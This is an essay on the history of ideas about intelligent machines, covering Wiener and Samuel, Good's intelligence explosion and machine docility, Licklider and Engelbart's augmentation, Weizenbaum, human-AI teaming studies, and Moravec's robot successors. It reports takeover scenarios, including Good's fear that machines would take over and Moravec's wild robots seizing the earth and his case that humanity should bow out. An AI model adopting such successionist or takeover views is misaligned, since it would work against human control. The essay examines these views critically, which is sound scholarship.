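The danger comes from combining a badly stated purpose with a machine that acts too fast for anyone to notice and correct the mistake. Either problem alone does little harm, and neither involves malice or consciousness. Asimov had already shown, with the robot Speedy circling a pool on Mercury, how reasonable orders can combine badly, and Wiener explained why the people watching might be too late to help.

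Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Masters want a slave to be clever enough to help and obedient enough to be safe, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As an example, he imagined an enslaved Greek philosopher controlling his less intelligent Roman owner. This argument is weaker than his bottle factory example, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get them.

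Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, except for rare malfunctions, puts out only what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary" ones derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion.

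Samuel's argument is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. It also fits the checkers program, which found new ways to win but never adopted a goal other than winning. But it does not address the bottle factory, where the machine follows its instructions exactly and nobody supposes that it has a will. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are what worried Wiener. If a programmer instructs a machine to score points in a war game, sacrificing the country may follow from that instruction by correct steps. Samuel showed that people would be at fault, which Wiener had never denied.

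Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He described Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed on the whole, but wrote separately of Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good had been a statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In the late 1950s he spent a few weeks at IBM assessing the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he then predicted that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. It would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on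 how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

He developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, which opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good finished the first draft in April 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good, who had seen computers help to win one war, hoped that better ones would rescue people from their other troubles. Popular writers still preferred monsters. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened a *Fortune* feature with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein. Good needed neither, because his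 argument runs almost entirely on a definition:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

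Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers treats this as the basic argument for the singularity, a term the novelist Vernor Vinge made popular.

People might never build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that building a machine as clever as a man was pointless because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes, that once anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, but he gave little reason for the figure. Step 3 has a smaller gap, since Good compares the machine with any one person, whereas large teams design computers using the work of earlier teams. A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still fall short of ten thousand of them, though its owners might make up the difference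 by running many copies.

Step 5 has a more serious problem. The earlier steps imply that each machine could be better than the last, but not that the improvements keep coming quickly. For that, Good must also assume that each improvement doesn't make the next one harder. Suppose that a machine with an ability of 1 does one unit of design work a year, a machine with an ability of 2 does two units, and so on. At first, every doubling of ability takes eight units of work. After four doublings the easy ideas run out, and each later doubling takes four times as much work as the one before.

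| Ability at the start | Work needed to double it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 32 | 128 | 4 |
| 64 | 512 | 8 |

In the first four rows, each year of effort brings a larger return than the last, as Good expected. If that went on for ever, the times would keep halving and never add up to more than sixteen years. In theory, ability would become infinite by then, though real factories and experiments would take time however clever the designer was. In the last three rows, the returns shrink. Every machine is still better than its maker, so steps 1 to 4 still hold, but the explosion has ended.

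In this example, the dividing line is where the work doubles each time ability doubles, so that every doubling takes equally long. Good's premise could therefore be a little weaker, allowing improvements to get harder as long as the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty. Whether it does depends on the engineering, not on how an ultraintelligent machine is defined. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued about this in a book-length debate. In his opening chapters, Hanson asks whether a firm whose tools improved its own tools would pull far ahead of its rivals, and whether the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had been running such a project.

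The example also shows that machines can leave people far behind without an intelligence explosion, although Good treated the two conclusions as one. After 29 years, the machine in the table is 128 times as able as the first one, even though its progress is slowing. If the first machine was as good at design as its human makers, people are far behind by then. Someone who doubts the explosion therefore still has to say how far machines will get before the returns run out.

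### Docility, and Good's change of mind

Good's sentence about the last invention includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the sentence usually omit this condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* page omits it too.

The condition looks circular, because people hardly need advice on control from a machine that is already docile, and they should not trust it from one that is not. But a docile machine might still help with its successors, which could be far harder to control. OpenAI's plan to have an automated researcher work on alignment rests on the same hope. However, a small fault in the first machine might pass through its advice into every machine built on it, with people understanding less of the process each time. Wiener would have added that they might not notice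 the problem until the process was over.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and before the century ended he had changed his mind about something more important. When he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself for the occasion, but nobody read it out. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it.

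In 1998, writing about himself in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his paper should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His paper had made the outcome depend on whether the machine was docile, but he now doubted that rival countries would hold back long enough to find out.

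## Licklider and Engelbart: computers that extend human thought

In March 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers should think together in real time. The person would set the goals and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. His proposal came two months before Norbert Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for people to correct them, and it was the first detailed programme for the human-centred view. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had built much of it by the end of the decade.

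Licklider and Engelbart both argued that a person with a computer would think better than a person without one. But Licklider suspected that in the long run, a person with a computer would think no better than the computer alone.

### Licklider's working day

Licklider's evidence in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) came from watching himself work. He wrote that he could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during his own working hours. He soon found that the main thing he did was keep records, and he settled for a rough picture.

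Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot, then saw the answer as soon as the graphs were finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, then learned what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted that he had often chosen problems because the clerical work looked manageable.

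Licklider knew that his notes on himself were a very small sample. If the figure is roughly right, a machine that took over all the clerical work would have let him do nearly seven times as much real thinking in the same hours. The figure made clerical work the obvious place to start, but it doesn't show that machines couldn't do the other 15 percent.

Licklider then divided the work according to what people and computers each did well in 1960. People would form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and evaluate what the computer produced. They would also handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen, which matter because there can be so many of them that one is likely to occur. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the results. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but Licklider expected its role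 there to be clearly secondary. That part of his division is now out of date, since computers read many kinds of image better than most people do.

For this to work, the computer had to answer quickly. Licklider imagined a general who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. A computer fast enough to converse with one person was too expensive for one person, so Licklider wanted many users to share it, and he pictured a network of "thinking centers" in ten or fifteen years. From 1962, as an official at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he could fund some of this work.

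### A partnership with an end date

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larvae feed inside the tree's ovary. Neither species can live without the other. He used the word to distinguish his idea from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine was a mere extension of a person's arm or eye, which is close to the limb theory in Butler's *Erewhon*. In the other, designers had tried to automate a system fully, failed, and kept people on for the jobs they could not automate. He said that the operators of some large computer systems were already there "more to help than to be helped".

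It is hard to keep symbiosis from turning into that last arrangement. If the computer takes over one task after another, a person who began as the senior partner may end up doing only the tasks that remain, even if their formal role never changes.

Licklider thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence rather than argue with them. His own claim was about the years before that happened. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop human-computer symbiosis and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

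Licklider also hedged on goals, writing that people would set them "at least in the early years". On the human-centred view, being in charge means setting the goals. He had therefore designed a human-centred programme while also forecasting human displacement, and the combination does not seem to have troubled him.

The period of partnership lasted longer than Licklider's fifteen years. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, points out that the programs Licklider cited as signs of rapid progress, such as the General Problem Solver, were false starts. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, also reads the paper as a case for augmentation that may be only a stage before full automation, though one long enough to be worth planning for. The delay is poor evidence that the partnership was stable, because it lasted partly because the machines that were supposed to end it did not work.

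### Engelbart's system and the brick

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in California, began from the observation that hardly anyone thinks with a bare brain. A shepherd with 27 sheep doesn't memorise each animal and check them off by appearance. He remembers a number and counts. In his 1962 report, Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described four means by which a culture extends what its members can do:

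- artefacts, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols;
- language, including the concepts into which people divide the world;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which they organise their work;
- training, which makes them skilled enough to use the rest.

Engelbart called a trained human, together with the language, artifacts and methodology that person uses, an H-LAM/T system, after the initials. He argued that engineers should improve the whole system at once. People solve large problems in small steps, and each step relies on smaller ones, so changing a small step can alter all the larger ones that depend on it.

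Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader. The writer would run the reader over a line of an old draft, and the machine would type that line into the new one. This would save some retyping, but Engelbart expected larger effects. A writer who can rearrange text easily, as word processors now allow, can put down thoughts in any order and sort them later. The writer can also follow more complicated trains of thought, because a tangled draft no longer takes a day to fix.

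Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads influence both their language and their capacity for thought. Nobody yet had a better tool to test this with, so he made a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick. Typing a short sentence took 7 seconds, and writing it by hand took 20. With the brick attached, writing it took 65 seconds, or 42 with larger, messier letters. He thought a civilisation whose best pencil was that unwieldy would have kept fewer records and done fewer long calculations, and that fewer people would have bothered to work out careful arguments on paper.

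The brick predictably slowed down writing. The rest is a thought experiment, and Engelbart claimed only that it gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. Still, it makes a good case that a tool can affect which thoughts are worth the effort. Licklider had found the same thing when he noticed that he avoided problems that needed too many graphs.

Licklider treated the person and the computer as two partners, one of which might outgrow the other, whereas Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system, including the person. He wanted that system to solve problems and to develop the person's comprehension. A computer that solved a problem in a way nobody understood would meet only the first aim. Because Engelbart chose comprehension as an aim, the system needs a person however good the computer becomes, but he had not shown that it needs one to get right answers.

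At a computer conference in San Francisco in December 1968, Engelbart gave a live demonstration of what his group had built. It lasted 90 minutes, according to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, and was later nicknamed "the Mother of All Demos". Engelbart edited text on a screen with a mouse, jumped between linked documents and worked on a shared display with colleagues about thirty miles away. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Charles Irby, who worked in the group for seven years, credits it with the mouse, multiple windows, editing across windows, and text and graphics on one screen. Irby is not a neutral witness, but the demonstration itself supports much of what he says.

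It showed that such a system could be built and that a skilled user could do impressive things with it. Engelbart did not measure whether using it made anyone think better. The computer industry later adopted the mouse, which takes a minute to learn, but mostly ignored his keyset, a five-key device for typing chords with one hand, which takes practice. He had wanted to improve tools, methods and training together, but the world mainly adopted the tools.

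### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen, argued for keeping people in charge for a reason that doesn't depend on how well they do the work. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned them into questions. If someone complained about "everybody", it could ask who in particular they were thinking of. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's later recollection that he was startled when people quickly became emotionally involved with the program and addressed it in intimate terms.

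In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might get some of them right. He objected that they would always make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024).

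John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having claimed that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a limit on computers' intelligence. He had claimed that a computer's intelligence must always be alien in some human affairs, because it learns about the world through experiences unlike a human being's.

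His two formulations have different consequences. With "now", the ban would lapse if someone built a wise machine. "Always" makes it permanent, but the argument then has to rest on the machine's alien character, which is weak support because a judge from a rich family may also know little about a defendant's life. Weizenbaum made a better argument in a 1972 article, where he wrote that when a computer decides, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and nobody has a basis for challenging it. A defendant can demand reasons from a judge and appeal against them. Having an official sign the computer's verdict would not meet this objection if the official couldn't explain the verdict either.

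Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed most sharply about psychotherapy by machine. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that a patient treated by a computer would come to regard himself as a mere object. His answer is partly a prediction about patients, and ELIZA is weak evidence for it. ELIZA's users thought too highly of the program, talking to it as if it were a person, but that does not show they thought less of themselves.

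Like McCarthy, Ben Kuipers (1976), then at MIT, found the book's tone a problem. He thought its harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers obscured important concerns. Weizenbaum did not soften, and he later attacked Moravec's *Mind Children* too.

### When a human partner helps

Chess supplied the most popular evidence that a person with a machine beats a machine alone. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a year later Kasparov played an exhibition match in which he and his opponent could each consult a computer. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, although grandmasters with their own machines also entered. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine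 and a worse method. The result fits Engelbart's emphasis on method and training, to which the amateurs owed their win.

The advantage did not last. Those amateurs knew where their programs tended to go wrong and checked them against each other. As the engines improved, such mistakes became rare, and a person who overrules a leading engine today is nearly always wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, most top-level games now end in draws. This is partly specific to chess, which is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, and that limits what any partner could add.

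A hypothetical example shows why a person can contribute less as the machine improves. Suppose a machine answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a thousand questions, the person will be right and the machine wrong 70 times, while the machine will be right and the person wrong 270 times. If she overrules the machine whenever they disagree, the team scores 70 percent, the same as she would score alone. She helps only if she can identify enough of the 70 cases among the 340 disagreements. If the machine improves to 99 percent, there are only 7 such cases among 304 disagreements.

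*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, was a large test of the claim. It drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which had to measure people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It tested for "augmentation", which means that the combination does better than people alone, and "synergy", which means that it does better than either people or the AI alone.

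They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of 1 means the gap is as large as the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
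| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, as Licklider had expected, but on average the combination did worse than whichever partner was better alone. The third and fourth rows explain much of this. In an experiment on classifying bird pictures, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73, and the two together 69. People who were good at a task seem to have been better at knowing when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

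Tasks in which people chose between options showed losses on average. Tasks in which they created something, such as text or images, had significantly better results, with a small average gain that could have been due to chance. Only about a tenth of the results came from these creation tasks.

These averages are dated, since most of the AI systems in the sample were much weaker than those of 2026. The study's design also favours teamwork in which each partner can do the whole task, because every experiment needed a score for the AI alone and for people alone. Licklider proposed giving people and computers separate parts of a task, but very few of the experiments did this. The study is therefore strong evidence against having a person check a better machine's answers, but weaker evidence about dividing the work between them.

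A trial released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 points to communication as a further difficulty. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave ten written medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. Working directly from the scenarios, three chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots were already old by the time of publication, and newer ones may ask better questions. The tested chatbots also had some help when working alone, because a doctor had already written the kind of clear description of each illness that a real patient would have to provide.

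Tools meant to augment people can slow them down instead, and people may not notice. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. By February 2026 METR thought newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but it was struggling to measure by how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

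### Usefulness and values

If people should stay in charge because the team gets better results that way, their position depends on how good the machines are. Chess suggests that they can lose that position within a couple of decades, and the meta-analysis suggests that keeping a person in the loop out of caution may make the results worse. Licklider could accept this because he had promised only an interim partnership. Anyone who wants people to remain in charge permanently needs another argument or proof that some part of the work will always need them.

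Setting goals is the best candidate for such a part. Every experiment above had a score, and people decided what would count towards it. The rules of chess define winning, but no similar rules define what a hospital or a government should try to achieve. A machine might predict what people would choose, perhaps better than they could themselves, but even a correct prediction would not mean that people had made the choice. Here the argument shifts from the claim that people are useful to the claim that they are entitled to choose, whether or not they choose well.

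Weizenbaum's view starts from that kind of claim, so test scores can't refute it, but they can show what harm it might do. If a machine became clearly better than judges at telling the guilty from the innocent, insisting on human judges would send some innocent people to prison, and anyone who holds Weizenbaum's view has to explain why that is justified. They may have a good answer for criminal trials, where the defendant is owed reasons from someone who can take responsibility for them, but a poor one for reading X-rays, where most patients mainly want the right diagnosis. The people running the human-centred programmes of 2025 and 2026 have to make the same choice with far more capable machines.

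A rule based on values also needs people willing to enforce it, as chess has. Engines have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, but tournaments still match people against each other and expel anyone who secretly consults a computer. Players and spectators keep to the rule because they want to see what people can do. An army or a company that gave up a better machine on principle would have to worry about rivals that used one.

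## Moravec's Mind Children: robots as humanity's heirs

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to keep building better machines until there was nothing left that people did best. He reasoned that any firm or army that gave up a better machine would lose to a rival that kept it. He thought this would happen within about fifty years, and he looked forward to it. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) made the case to general readers, and *Robot* updated it ten years later. By then he had spent more than two decades trying to make robots that could cross a room without hitting obstacles.

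### From the retina to the brain

Moravec wanted to know how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. Its layers of cells pick out spots, edges and movement in the image that falls on them, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, gave the calculation:

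1. The retina sends its results to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre delivers about ten results a second, which makes 10 million results a second.
2. A vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, about the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.
3. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

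Moravec estimated that the human brain had about a million times the power of a desktop computer. The price of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900, so a millionfold improvement would take forty years. He therefore expected a personal computer to match the brain in about 2028.

The compromise in step 3 looks like a guess, but at that rate of progress a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. If Moravec had multiplied by 1,000, he would have got about 2021, and if he had multiplied by 100,000, about 2035. The forecast depends much more on the price of computing continuing to fall.

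Moravec (1998) changed both parts of the calculation for his second book. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he dropped the compromise and scaled by volume, which raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold. He also found that progress had sped up.

| | *Mind Children* (1988) | *Robot* (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, instructions per second | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Brain compared with retina | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
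| Whole brain, instructions per second | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Time for computing power per dollar to double | about 2 years | 1 year |

A personal computer in 1997 ran about 100 million instructions a second, a millionth of the new target. Doubling every year would close that gap in twenty years. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec more cautiously allowed thirty or forty, which fits the slower doubling times of earlier decades. The hardware forecast turned out well. By 2025, the best gaming graphics card did roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second.

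It is less clear that this is how much power a mind needs. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 had about one thirtieth of the power Moravec assigned to a human brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used, and almost any other fraction would have sounded as plausible. The estimate is also based on the power an efficient program needs to do the retina's job. A program that imitated the retina cell by cell would need far more, and Moravec's best-known idea comes closer to requiring such a program.

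### Culture out of the hands of genes

In *After Life*, Moravec described evolution as a series of ways to store discoveries. For billions of years only genes stored them, and each new experiment needed a new body. Then nervous systems appeared that could learn within one lifetime. Animals began to learn from each other's example, and people passed on what they knew through language, later through books and computers. He thought people had come to inherit much of their capability from culture instead of genes.

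Moravec expected that culture would no longer need human bodies to carry it on once machines could maintain, build and improve themselves. "Our DNA will find itself out of a job," he wrote, in a passage on organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* page. He expected cultural change to sweep humanity aside and "its own artificial progeny" to replace it.

He called this a genetic takeover, a phrase that *Memetic Takeover* traces to a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first genes on earth were clay crystals, and that DNA was at first useful to them but eventually replicated without them. Moravec thought DNA would now be superseded in the same way.

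Other scientists have since defended the first half of the argument. Nautilus reports that the researchers Waring and Wood think culture now shapes human evolution much faster than genes can. But their claim is about humans, and it doesn't follow that culture could continue without them. The comparison with clay also gives Moravec less reason for hope. If Cairns-Smith was right, DNA took over the clay's role but kept nothing like a message from the clay. A new carrier of inheritance keeps what helps it spread, so machines that no longer needed people might not preserve Shakespeare.

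### A brain replaced layer by layer

Moravec wrote in *After Life* that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed that people become machines too, through mind uploading, an idea Ray Kurzweil later presented to a much larger public. As a schoolboy, Moravec had already asked a classmate at what point a person would stop being human if someone replaced his neurons one at a time.

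In *After Life*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests its hand on the brain. Sensors in the hand map the top few millimetres of tissue and record the signals that pass through it. The surgeon uses this data to write a program that responds as the tissue does. While the patient presses a button, the program's signals to the rest of her brain override those of the tissue, and she should feel no difference. When she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and starts on the next layer down. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand and the old body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens her eyes in a new body, in the style and colour she chose.

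Many people would object that this kills the patient and builds someone who resembles her. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) called that view body identity, because it makes a person depend on the material of a particular body. His own view, pattern identity, was that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and that the rest is "mere jelly".

Moravec compared a person to a message. However many copies a printer makes of the words "I am not jelly", there is only one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. In his view, if a machine scanned someone and built two duplicates, both would similarly be that person. Destroying one immediately would kill nobody, because everything that person might have done would still be possible. After a year the two would have different memories, so destroying either would be murder.

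The surgery makes this view attractive because the patient never loses her train of thought. But Moravec went on to say that a quick scan and a copy would do just as well, and copying lacks that continuity. Comparing a person to a message doesn't solve this problem. Nobody minds which copy of a message survives, because burning the paper does nothing to the message, but a person who wakes up as the duplicate due for destruction has a good deal to lose. Moravec called this kind of fear an evolutionary hangover from a time when everyone had only one copy. He may be right, but explaining where the fear came from doesn't show that it is mistaken.

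He also doubted that the uploaded person would last. Uploaded minds could swap memories and skills, and those who wanted to keep up would have strong reasons to replace their own with better ones. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Uploading therefore begins as a form of merger, but on Moravec's account the result is much the same as displacement, though it comes a few generations later and with the consent of the person uploaded.

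### Competition and retirement

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec called the arrival of intelligent machines inevitable, barring a cataclysm. He expected people to take each step for good reasons of their own, because every improvement would make money for its builders and save its users trouble. He did not suppose that anyone would decide to replace humanity. A company would automate its assembly line, then its bookkeeping, then design and planning, and finally its management. He predicted that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people.

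In *Robot*, Moravec used a comparison from natural history to explain how losing jobs to robots could lead to human extinction. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals spread south and drove most of the southern marsupials to extinction, usually by living better on the same resources. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding against each other for land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live. A firm that could earn ten times as much from solar panels on a field as a farmer earns from wheat would buy the field, and bread would cost a little more. As with people and gorillas, this would not require hatred, and the robots would not need to be conscious.

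The argument holds only for an unregulated market, and Moravec proposed regulation. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Platt asked him how people without jobs would live. Moravec answered that governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. People would write laws into the companies' programs, including antitrust rules to break up any firm that grew too large, and the law-abiding companies would police the rest. Platt objected that this used a second set of rules to fix a problem that robots had created by breaking the first set. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He called writing these laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

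He did not expect them to hold for ever. Companies would move their factories and research into space, where sunlight and minerals are plentiful. Then a company would go bankrupt on earth and leave its robots in the asteroid belt with no owner. Moravec called such robots "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would compete, improve themselves and eventually want the earth, and he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". Afterwards the robots might recreate humanity in a simulation out of historical interest. Some critics would call this hope religious.

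Moravec's synopsis distinguishes tame machines, which people could persuade to support them "for a while", from wild ones, to which the future belongs. The Futurist (1999) summed this up as a long, idyllic retirement in which people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature reserve. The weak point is the bankruptcy that leaves intelligent machines unsupervised in space. A law against this is hardly harder to imagine than the laws he had already proposed, and he gave no reason why people who could write those laws would forget this one. He could answer that a single failure, anywhere and at any time, would be enough. That is a strong argument that the arrangement is fragile, but it may still last a long time if enough people work to maintain it.

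### Why he called them children

Moravec knew that many people found this future appalling. He wrote in his synopsis that he was less alarmed because he regarded the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better, and he argued that humanity should likewise give its mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

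Calling the robots our children implies, among other things, that they would take after us. Moravec reasoned that they would, because they would start from programs that people had written and learn everything they knew from people, as children do. This is plausible for the tame robots. But in his own account the future belongs to the wild ones, which have gone through a runaway evolution in space, where only competition decides what survives. They would keep only the inherited traits that were useful to them there, and he offered no reason to think that kindness or a love of music would be.

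Calling robots our children also suggests that it is natural for us to make way for them. But parents die whether or not they have children, so they lose nothing they could have kept by leaving the world to the next generation. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, though Moravec argued that an asteroid, a change in the sun or an incurable disease will eventually destroy any species that stays on one planet. This is a good reason to build machines that can protect people or take them elsewhere, but a poor reason for humanity to give up its place. Parents also seldom believe that their children can succeed only if everyone else's children disappear, and people who have babies in 2040 might reasonably ask why robots have a better claim to be humanity's heirs.

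Still, Moravec's comparison of robots to children gave people a reason to care how their successors fared. Butler's letter about machines had not done this, because it presented the successors as strangers. Today's successionists continue to rely on Moravec's comparison.

### Moravec's paradox and the robots of 2026

Moravec's forecasts came from a surprise he had experienced himself. By the early 1970s computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, but a computer with a camera and a robot arm took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec spent most of that decade teaching a robot to cross a room. In 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet.

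Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, concluded that reasoning is, in absolute terms, "much easier than perceiving and acting". People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do it well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people are bad at it, but did not know this until they could compare themselves with machines.

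He therefore expected robots to climb the same ladder as animals. In the 1993 article he gave each step about ten years:

- 2000 to 2010: reptile-like robots that do household and factory jobs from fixed programs.
- 2010 to 2020: robots like simple mammals, which learn from success and failure.
- 2020 to 2030: robots like monkeys or apes, which rehearse tasks in an internal simulation of the world.
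- 2030 to 2040: robots that reason as people do.

In 2008, Moravec still predicted in *Rise of the Robots*, *Scientific American*'s update of his 1999 article, that human-sized robots with the minds of lizards would be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010. That did not happen, though a human-sized robot at the University of California, Berkeley, did fold fifty towels in a row without a failure that year. This was a real advance, but each towel took almost 25 minutes. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid called NEO in October 2025, it still planned to have human operators remotely steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

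Other kinds of robot have done better. Vacuum cleaners that map a home, which Moravec described in 1999, are now ordinary products, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Engineers routinely train walking robots in simulation before testing them on real ground, as he expected they would this decade. But the abilities he expected last have arrived before those he expected first. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, though neither system could do a physical chore such as clearing a table.

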